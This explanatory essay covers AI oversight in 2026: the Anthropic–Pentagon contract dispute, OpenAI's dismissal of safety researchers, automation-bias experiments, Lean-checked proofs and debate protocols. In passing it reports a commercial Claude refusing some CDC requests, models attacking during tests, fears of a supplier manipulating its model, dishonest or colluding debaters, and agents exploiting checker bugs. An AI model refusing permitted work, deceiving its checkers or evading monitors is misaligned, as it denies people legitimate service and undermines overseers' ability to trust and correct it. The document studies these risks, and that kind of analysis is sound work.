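In the defence dispute, Anthropic was a supplier setting conditions on its customer, the government. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing.

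The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what followed. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Amodei gave up most of them but kept these two, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the department would either label the company a supply-chain risk, treating Claude as a danger to national security, or treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply it without the restrictions.

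Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could do no business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. In March the department ordered staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

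The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". The principle is sound, because officials answer to voters for the conduct of a war and Amodei does not. But Anthropic's veto was only a formal right. The company couldn't see how the department used its dedicated version of Claude and had no technical means of blocking a forbidden use, so the department already had most of the real authority over individual uses. Training can still cause a model to refuse. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

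Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and denied it a fair process. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It argued instead that it did not trust Anthropic, which Lin considered insufficient. The department could choose another supplier, but it could not impose such broad penalties on Anthropic.

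On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department under a separate law on supply-chain security. Judge Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses that the department regards as authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November, so Anthropic remained subject to this designation, though it had defeated the other one.

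Both courts faced the same gap in verification. Nobody can prove how a model will behave by examining its weights, and a customer who trusts the current version may distrust the next. Lin wanted evidence that this supplier was likely to sabotage its product, while the appeals court let the department act on a plausible fear. A reliable way to check each new version before installing it would have given both courts a better basis for their decisions than trust in the supplier.

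Even the Pentagon found it hard to replace its supplier. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department had many others to choose from, but the department gave itself until early September, 180 days, to complete the removal. In late September Huamani described the removal as still under way, although the lawsuits may have slowed it. The government also hasn't broken with the company entirely. Lin noted that it was discussing the use of Mythos in several sensitive contexts, and the NSA, which Anthropic had been telling about the cryptographic flaws, is part of the defence department.

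### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both accounts that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

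The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. All three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because a researcher can break a rule on confidential information by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needs to know. To judge the case, an outsider would have to learn what the three shared, what their instructions allowed and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by other staff. OpenAI holds most of that evidence. OpenAI may have had good grounds, since a company that guards dangerous capabilities can't let each employee decide what information leaves the company.

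Whatever the truth about the three, evaluators depend on people in their position. METR's July investigation drew on conversations with OpenAI researchers, who helped it understand how the company had assembled the data. California's whistleblower protections leave out reports to evaluators, so it's unclear whether they would help someone who spoke to METR. Anthropic's agreement with METR deals with this better by giving employees permission in advance. Such a clause would put little burden on a company and remove much of the uncertainty about what staff may disclose, though the company could still decline to renew it.

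It will be difficult to find out whether the dismissals silenced anyone, because a drop in reported problems looks the same from outside whether employees have become cautious or the company has fewer problems.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who knew first | Who acted | What outsiders couldn't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic flaws | Anthropic and OpenAI | The companies restricted the findings; the NSA issued a warning | How serious the flaws are, and whether anyone paused research |
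| Hugging Face attack | Insiders held the records; the date they noticed is not public | OpenAI slowed training and admitted METR | Events and repairs outside the agreed scope |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic halted tests and notified those affected | Whether Claude missed other incidents |
| AISI's test | AISI | AISI reported it; Anthropic tightened access | Little about the test itself, since a public body ran it |
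| Defence dispute | Both sides knew the terms | The department excluded Claude; the courts reviewed the decision | How the department used Claude, and how later versions would behave |
| OpenAI dismissals | OpenAI and the three researchers | OpenAI dismissed them | What they shared, and whether the rules were fair |

Formal rights mattered most in the defence dispute, where the parties had a contract, a statute and a judge. Elsewhere, outsiders learned mostly through voluntary disclosure. The government's power over developers also varied. In February it put enormous public pressure on one company over two contract terms, and the company still refused. If the reports about the NSA are right, a quiet request may have achieved more, but outsiders can't confirm that. Both cases cast some doubt on the premise that a state can compel a developer, because a developer resisted in the first and officials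 may not know whether everyone complied in the second.

A few disclosed cases can't establish how often such incidents happen, because they come from companies that searched their records and chose to publish. METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Dividing Anthropic's four incidents by 481 million transcripts would give a tiny and useless rate, because in most of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to attack anyone.

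The cases can't be used to rank the companies either. Anthropic has reported more separate incidents than OpenAI, but it may have looked harder, and a developer that has reported none may have been careful or lucky, or may not have looked. Tests of hacking ability with the safeguards off also don't give a good estimate of how models behave for ordinary customers. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the findings. That would produce a much better sample, though it would still include only incidents that someone at the company, or a model working for it, had noticed.

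## Experiments on how well people catch a machine's errors

The most common safeguard on AI systems in ordinary use is to require a person to check for mistakes and approve what the system proposes. Researchers test this safeguard by planting errors in the system's advice and counting how many the person misses.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, which aviation researchers described first, is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when the available evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of this bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the images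 correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the rates were 82.3% and 45.5%. The product did not exist, so the experiment measured how people respond to advice they believe comes from AI.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23).

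The outcome depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the person was better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, an AI scored 73% both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI on the reviews, and 81% alone and 90% with the AI on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to ignore its advice. If so, a reviewer has less to add as models improve. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as the referee does.

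### Wrong advice from chatbots

Most of those experiments predate chatbots that argue fluently for their answers. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting a chatbot's answer with little scrutiny. They gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A third of the participants worked alone. The rest could consult GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others.

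People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to a chatbot solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. People who consulted the chatbot followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half the chatbot's answers were wrong.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people decline to answer when they can't check the advice they get, which is often the sensible response. Its five experiments, with 3,132 participants, asked about small visual details in films, which the chosen AI model almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, they declined 36% of the questions without AI and 6% with it. In a later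 experiment, a correct answer earned ten cents, a wrong one cost ten cents, and a reminder of this appeared before every question. People then declined 41% without AI and 8% with it. In another experiment, with no money at stake, people with AI got 10% of the questions right, compared with 28% for people without it, yet their confidence was 76 out of 100, compared with 30. These results support the premise that uninformed overseers accept what the AI proposes, though answering film trivia for small sums is very different from doing a job.

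Errors in AI advice can mislead trained professionals too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in summer 2025, in which doctors diagnosed six fictitious cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that included evaluating AI output critically. Half the doctors received deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations, and they scored about 14 percentage points lower than the other half. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors took part and most in both groups consulted the model.

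The experiment closest to the benefits agency's case is in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food benefits to 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. Caseworkers without a chatbot got 49% right. The others saw chatbot suggestions, whose overall accuracy the researchers had set at between 53% and 100%. Scores averaged 57% with the worst chatbots and 76% with the best.

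The caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. Even when all of the chatbot's suggestions were correct, they got only 65% of the hard questions right. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and they agreed with bad chatbots about as often as with good ones.

Evidence from real workplaces is more encouraging but harder to interpret. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. The first had access to an assistant called JudgeGPT and training tailored to it, the second had JudgeGPT and general training, and the third had only general training. Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that by the time 487 judges had completed the programme, the median district was resolving 6.3% more cases and appeals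 had fallen slightly. The fall is a good sign, but appeals reveal only the mistakes that a losing party notices and can afford to contest. The researchers didn't report how often the assistant invented material.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that doctors in real clinics copied a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish their notes from those of doctors who worked without the chatbot. But the notes would look the same if the doctors had ignored it.

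### An operator who could not review the code

Programmers increasingly approve more code than they can read. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) mentions a programmer who went from producing a few hundred lines a week to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting coding agents. It also cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which agents helped people finish a first task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. Most of the advantage disappeared when they had to extend the program without the agent.

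Ferris and Bonilla's own case study, from October 2026, is about an operator without formal software training who used agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice. The platform handles scheduling, payroll, note-taking and other tasks. They interviewed the operator twice and compared her account with six months of project records.

She delegated the coding and much of its technical review to agents. One agent wrote each change, and another, which had not seen the first one's conversation, reviewed it. She decided what to build, which approach to take, what went live and which lessons the agents could store for later sessions. She tried out changes in a private copy of the system before approving them, and the agents had no access to live data. She therefore exercised control mainly where an agent's work would have lasting effects.

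This arrangement worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved as intended. For everything else she relied on automatic signals, and several of them misled her:

- **Backups:** monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.
- **Audits:** one audit stopped running without raising an alarm.
- **Pass rates:** one report counted only the checks that returned a result. If 10 of 100 checks had never run and the other 90 had passed, it would have shown 100%.
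- **Repairs:** a monitor mistook legitimate long-running work for a failure and repeatedly started an automatic repair, which disrupted operations.

The operator responded by deliberately recreating known failures to see whether the tests caught them. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. Ferris and Bonilla recommend asking of any such signal whether it measures the intended outcome, whether the check actually ran, whether missing results stay visible, and what the signal can trigger without human approval. They also compared her checks with four outside security references and found that the checks covered 69 of 84 relevant items. That is a respectable share for someone who couldn't have written the software, but it doesn't establish that the platform is secure. The reviewing agents also belonged to the same model family as the one that wrote the code,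 so they may have shared its blind spots. With one operator and no comparison group, the study can't establish whether her methods reduced defects.

### What helps a reviewer

People with more time don't necessarily use it to check a chatbot's answers. In a second experiment, with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Accuracy with the chatbot available fell from 52% to 39% under the time limit, but people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong advice about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%).

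Paying people for correct answers and telling them immediately whether each answer was right helped more. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, which had 450 participants, those who received both the money and the feedback rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. The experiment didn't test the two separately, but money alone had little effect in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, so feedback probably matters a great deal.

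Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the machine. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check independently. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups of people and models together outperformed either alone because their different errors cancelled out. A reviewer who reads only the machine's summary of a file loses much of this benefit.

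Explanations from the machine itself are a weaker substitute. Vaccaro and colleagues found that they made no significant difference. However, a newer radiology study, *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, reports that step-by-step reasoning from a model raised doctors' accuracy by about 12 points over working without one, while the model's standard output raised it by 5. The step-by-step format may have helped because a doctor can compare each step with the scan.

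People who make a judgement before seeing the AI's should keep some independence, but there is little evidence for this. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that designs that make people think before accepting advice can reduce overreliance. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after consulting a chatbot, and their accuracy rose. No group saw the chatbot's answer first, so the order may not have contributed to the improvement. Recording a first judgement also lets an employer see how often the machine changes people's minds and whether those changes are for the better.

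*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on whether knowing a model's error rate helps people catch its errors. In the experiment, 72 doctors assessed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of its recommendations. Some doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on the average of scores from three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The individual ratings probably account for most of the improvement, because an overall accuracy figure can't identify which three recommendations are wrong.

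None of these experiments varied the reviewer's power to refuse. Liu and Xu argue in *Human-controllable AI* (2025) that a doctor who disputes an AI diagnosis must be able to change it and that the change must take effect. The healthcare platform gives this some support, because its worst disruption came from a monitor that could act without the operator's approval. But participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiment could always decline, and they seldom did once they had AI. People need the right to refuse in order to have real authority, but they may not use it.

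### Total error with and without AI

People make mistakes without AI too, so the fair comparison is total error with and without it. Experimenters who plant errors in a machine's output often set its error rate far above a real product's. Their results can still be used to calculate how accurate the machine has to be to reduce total error.

Let U be people's accuracy without advice, R their accuracy with right advice and W their accuracy with wrong advice. Advice from a machine that is right with probability p reduces total error if pR + (1−p)W is greater than U, which means p must exceed (U−W)/(R−W).

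| Task | U | R | W | Machine must be right more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles (Shaw and Nave) | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% of the time |
| Food-benefit questions (Gosciak and colleagues) | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% of the time |
| Only the easy food-benefit questions | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% of the time |

The second row covers 35 questions for which the researchers had prepared wrong suggestions. These questions were harder than average. The third row is based on only four of them, so its threshold is rough. The calculation also assumes that people respond in the same way however accurate the machine is, which fits how the caseworkers in Gosciak and colleagues' study behaved.

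The objection is therefore largely right for hard tasks, where even a machine that is usually wrong can reduce total error. For easy tasks, the machine must be much more accurate to do so. A real chatbot for caseworkers scored 85% on the study's questions, which leaves little margin.

A third option is to use the machine without a reviewer. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 doctors, in which those with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors, so using it without a doctor was the most accurate option in this trial.

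There are reasons besides accuracy to keep human reviewers. A faulty model can repeat one mistake in every similar case, and somebody has to answer for the decision. People also seem to find human review fairer. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) asked 7,651 participants to evaluate decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Giving a human the final say over an algorithm's recommendation removed at least part of the gap in perceived fairness between machines and human judges. This calls for some caution, because human approval may reassure the public even when reviewers rarely change a decision.

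### What this means for the benefits agency

The agency also has to count the correct drafts that its referees overturn. Suppose 100 of its 1,000 monthly drafts are wrong and its referees behave like the people who consulted Shaw and Nave's chatbot in the first experiment. They would catch about 20 of the wrong drafts but overturn about 66 of the 900 correct ones. The agency would then send out about 146 wrong decisions, compared with 100 if the referees had signed every draft.

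Trained referees with the full file should do considerably better than volunteers solving puzzles, but the agency can't know this without measuring how often referees accept wrong drafts and how often they reject right ones. It could mix drafts it knows to be right with the planted wrong ones, and tell referees immediately how they did. For a random sample of appeals, referees could also record their own decision before opening the draft.

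## Mathematical proofs that can be checked without trusting their source

Planting errors among an agency's drafts would measure how well its referees check, but wouldn't make any one draft easier to check. For some tasks, most clearly in mathematics, a checker can confirm an answer with far less work than it took to find, and without knowing who or what found it.

### Freivalds' test

Suppose a customer sends a computing company two matrices, A and B, which are tables of numbers with n rows and n columns. The company returns a third matrix, C, and claims that it is the product AB. The ordinary way to compute AB takes n multiplications for each of its n² entries, or a billion in total when n = 1,000. A customer who checks C by repeating all of them saves no work by delegating.

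In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a cheaper check:

1. Toss a coin n times and write the results as a list r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the answer. This gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two lists differ anywhere. Otherwise repeat with new tosses.

Multiplying a table by a list takes n² multiplications, and each round does this three times. Twenty rounds therefore take 20 × 3 × 10⁶ = 6 × 10⁷ multiplications, about a seventeenth of the work.

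A correct C passes every round, because A(Br) always equals (AB)r. If C is wrong, the table of differences D = AB − C has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. C passes a round only if Dr is all zeros. The i-th number in Dr is that entry times the j-th toss, plus terms that don't depend on the j-th toss. Whatever the other tosses were, at most one of the two possible results of the j-th toss makes that number zero. So a wrong C passes one round with probability at most 1/2, and 20 rounds with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, which is less than one in a million.

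Recomputing entries at random would do much worse. With the same 6 × 10⁷ multiplications, the customer could recompute 60,000 of the million entries and would miss a single wrong entry 94% of the time. Freivalds' test also works even if the company is careless or dishonest, as long as the company has to hand over C before the customer tosses the coins.

### How a proof assistant works

To check a traditional written proof, a reader has to follow the whole argument, and no mathematician can do that for every result they use. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) calls this problem a "trust bottleneck". With a proof assistant such as Lean, a program does the checking.

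The user first states the theorem in a formal language with exact rules. Then the user or an AI writes a proof. Much of Lean helps with this, for example by filling in routine steps, but nobody has to trust those parts of Lean, because a small program called the kernel checks every step of the resulting proof against the rules of logic.

The kernel also needs axioms, which it accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The other two let a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection and treat equivalent objects as equal. Someone could cheat by adding a fourth axiom stating that the theorem is true and then "prove" it in one line, so a careful checker lists every axiom a theorem depends on.

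Proofs can also build on earlier ones. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Lean's main library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Writing formal proofs used to be very slow. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. The proof ran to 13 million lines, far more than anyone will read. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, puts unreviewed AI proofs in the same class as deliberately misleading ones and recommends the strictest checks for both.

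### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Torres adds that a human-written 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis appeared the same day, and that readers using AI reported problems in it within hours.

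The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They worked through four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

| Question | What could go wrong | What the communities found |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what people think it means? | The code proves a different theorem | Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement |
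| Does the code compile? | Parts are missing or broken | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported file |
| Does the code prove that statement? | A theorem with the right name has different contents | Two independent tools matched it to Mathlib's statement |
| Is the proof valid? | A bug makes the kernel accept a false proof | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it |

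Mathlib's two-line statement of the Riemann hypothesis says that every complex number at which the zeta function is zero, other than 1 and the negative even integers, has real part 1/2. Loeffler and Stoll had reported on a formal statement of the hypothesis the year before, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so it's unlikely that anyone shaped the wording to suit this proof.

Checking took far less time than finding the proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT reports that one checker went through the exported proof in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads, and another took 28 minutes on 80. Sutherland listed separately the checks that were still running and two older checkers that couldn't process one of the proof's definitions and so didn't check it, whereas the healthcare platform's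 pass rate hid checks that had never run.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo also compiled all 175,187 files and found that the results depend only on the three standard axioms. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version about 76,000 lines long. Six checkers had accepted it by the next day, as Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

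Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, so a model from the family that found the proof also helped to check it. That kind of overlap was a weakness when Anthropic had Claude search its transcripts for break-ins. It matters much less here because the result came from the checking programs, which anyone with a large enough computer can rerun without Claude.

### When the checker is wrong

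Kernels do have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces this to a missing check in the kernel. Lean's developers had a repair ready an hour after receiving the bug report. A week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted the proof, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had already fixed. Two separate checkers are therefore safer than one, but only if both are up to date.

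Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with their own proofs of correctness. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The official kernel checked that proof, so a bug in the official kernel could in principle hide a bug in con-leche. Errors in the compiler could also get through, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a second programming language and prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm.

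AI agents might in theory look for such bugs instead of doing the mathematics. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an agent try this without being asked. For the Riemann proof, an agent would have had to fool several different checkers at once.

A valid proof can be unintelligible. Rubinstein's guide to the argument is 265 pages long and still rests on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can accept a proof they don't understand, but a claimant who has lost an appeal is owed reasons that a person can follow.

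### What "checked in Lean" leaves open

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error that broke an argument in one and a construction in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the withdrawn three did not. In a formal proof, Lean would have rejected the step with the wrong sign. Three withdrawals among the about 400 manuscripts without code don't give an error rate, because they count only the mistakes found so far.

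Even with code, the formal statement may not be the one people have in mind. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it because it is well formed, but nobody could prove it. The opposite mistake, making a statement too easy to prove, is more dangerous because a proof will pass every check and establish almost nothing.

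Buzzard also found that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes a similar difference in scope for OpenAI's December disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The Lean proof establishes one counterexample, which is all a disproof needs, while the six papers add that there are infinitely many.

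Some theorem statements are too long to check at a glance. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, and its original proof fills thousands of journal pages. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues put the whole proof into 43 million lines and found a problem in one of the published arguments, which they worked around. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Lean accepts the proof, since most mistakes would have made the theorem false. This is good evidence for the definitions, but it is weaker than the evidence the proof provides for the theorem.

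Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. The theorem is then proved, but the written argument may still be wrong. They show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, doesn't follow the written one. They also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. Because this result concerns all possible texts, it means that no program can answer Buzzard's first question in every case, but it doesn't prevent an expert from checking a particular two-line statement.

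### Questioning the supplier

A Lean proof is a finished document. In an "interactive proof", the checker can ask the prover questions and may need to read far less. *Delegating Computation* (2008), by Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum, presents an interactive proof designed for a customer who pays someone else to run a large computation.

The main tool is a way of checking a long sum. Suppose the supplier claims that 1 + 2x + 3xy, added up over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1, comes to 12. The true values are 1, 1, 3 and 6, which make 11. The customer asks for the subtotal over y as a formula in x. The correct formula is 7x + 2, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 11, so a cheating supplier has to send a different one, such as 8x + 2. The customer then picks a random value, say x = 5. The supplier's formula gives a subtotal of 42, but the true subtotal is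 37, so the supplier must support the false figure in the next round with a false formula in y. The customer picks a random y and works out the original expression at that point. The false formula will almost certainly give a different number, because two different straight lines meet at no more than one point.

The customer saves no work when the sum has only four terms, but a sum over 20 variables has more than a million terms and the conversation still takes only 20 rounds. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum treat a computation as layers of additions and multiplications, and use such sums to turn a claim about one layer into a claim about the layer before it. The last claim is about the input, which the customer already has.

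The guarantee holds even against a supplier with unlimited computing power. It requires the customer to choose values that the supplier can't predict, and to specify the computation exactly. The customer saves the most work when the computation has a regular structure and many steps that can run in parallel. Such a proof establishes that a particular program produced a given output from a given input, so it could show which model wrote a draft, but not whether the draft is right.

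### Models that prove their own answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum (2024) trained a model to supply a proof with each answer. Their test case was the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two others. For 84 and 30, the model should answer 6 and add that 6 = 3 × 30 − 1 × 84. The checker confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation is true. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 1 × 84, which is 6, so it cannot be larger than 6. If the model answered 3, it could not supply a valid equation, because adding or subtracting multiples of 84 and 30 always gives a multiple of 6.

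Training gives an assurance only on average, so the model may fail to prove some of its answers. The checker rejects every wrong divisor, whatever the input or the model, so a customer can discard unproved answers and rely on the rest. This works only where someone has already built a sound checker for the task. Lean is one for mathematics, and a model that writes Lean proofs works on the same principle.

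*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) extended the idea by training the checker as well, and tried it on tasks that included finding bugs in code. A trained checker can handle questions for which nobody knows an exact test, but because it has learned from examples, it no longer gives an absolute guarantee against wrong answers.

### Debate between models

In debate, the checker is a person. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) that two models argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. Suppose one model claims that a 400-page appeal file contains no warning letter from the employer. Its opponent can refute this only by citing a page that contains the letter, so the judge can check that page instead of reading all 400.

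The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than defending one. The opponent must be able to find the flaw, the judge must recognise it when shown, and the two models must not collude. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described how the first assumption can fail when a dishonest debater breaks a false claim into so many plausible steps that neither side can tell where the mistake is. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed rules under which an honest debater can win with modest computation against a far more powerful opponent, but their proof covers only questions that break down into steps the judge can check.

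*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with human judges, who chose between two answers to questions about stories they hadn't read. They got 60% right without help and 88% after a debate. The debaters could quote the story, and the system marked which quotations were genuine. The marked quotations gave the judges some hard information, in Aghion and Tirole's terms.

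### Machine-checked software

Proof assistants can also check programs, though few companies could afford this until recently. In *We have proof automation now*, Langley (2026) writes that the engineers who verified seL4, the core of an operating system, spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the code. Langley argues that AI is well suited to this work because, once the statement is right, it hardly matters how clumsy the proof is.

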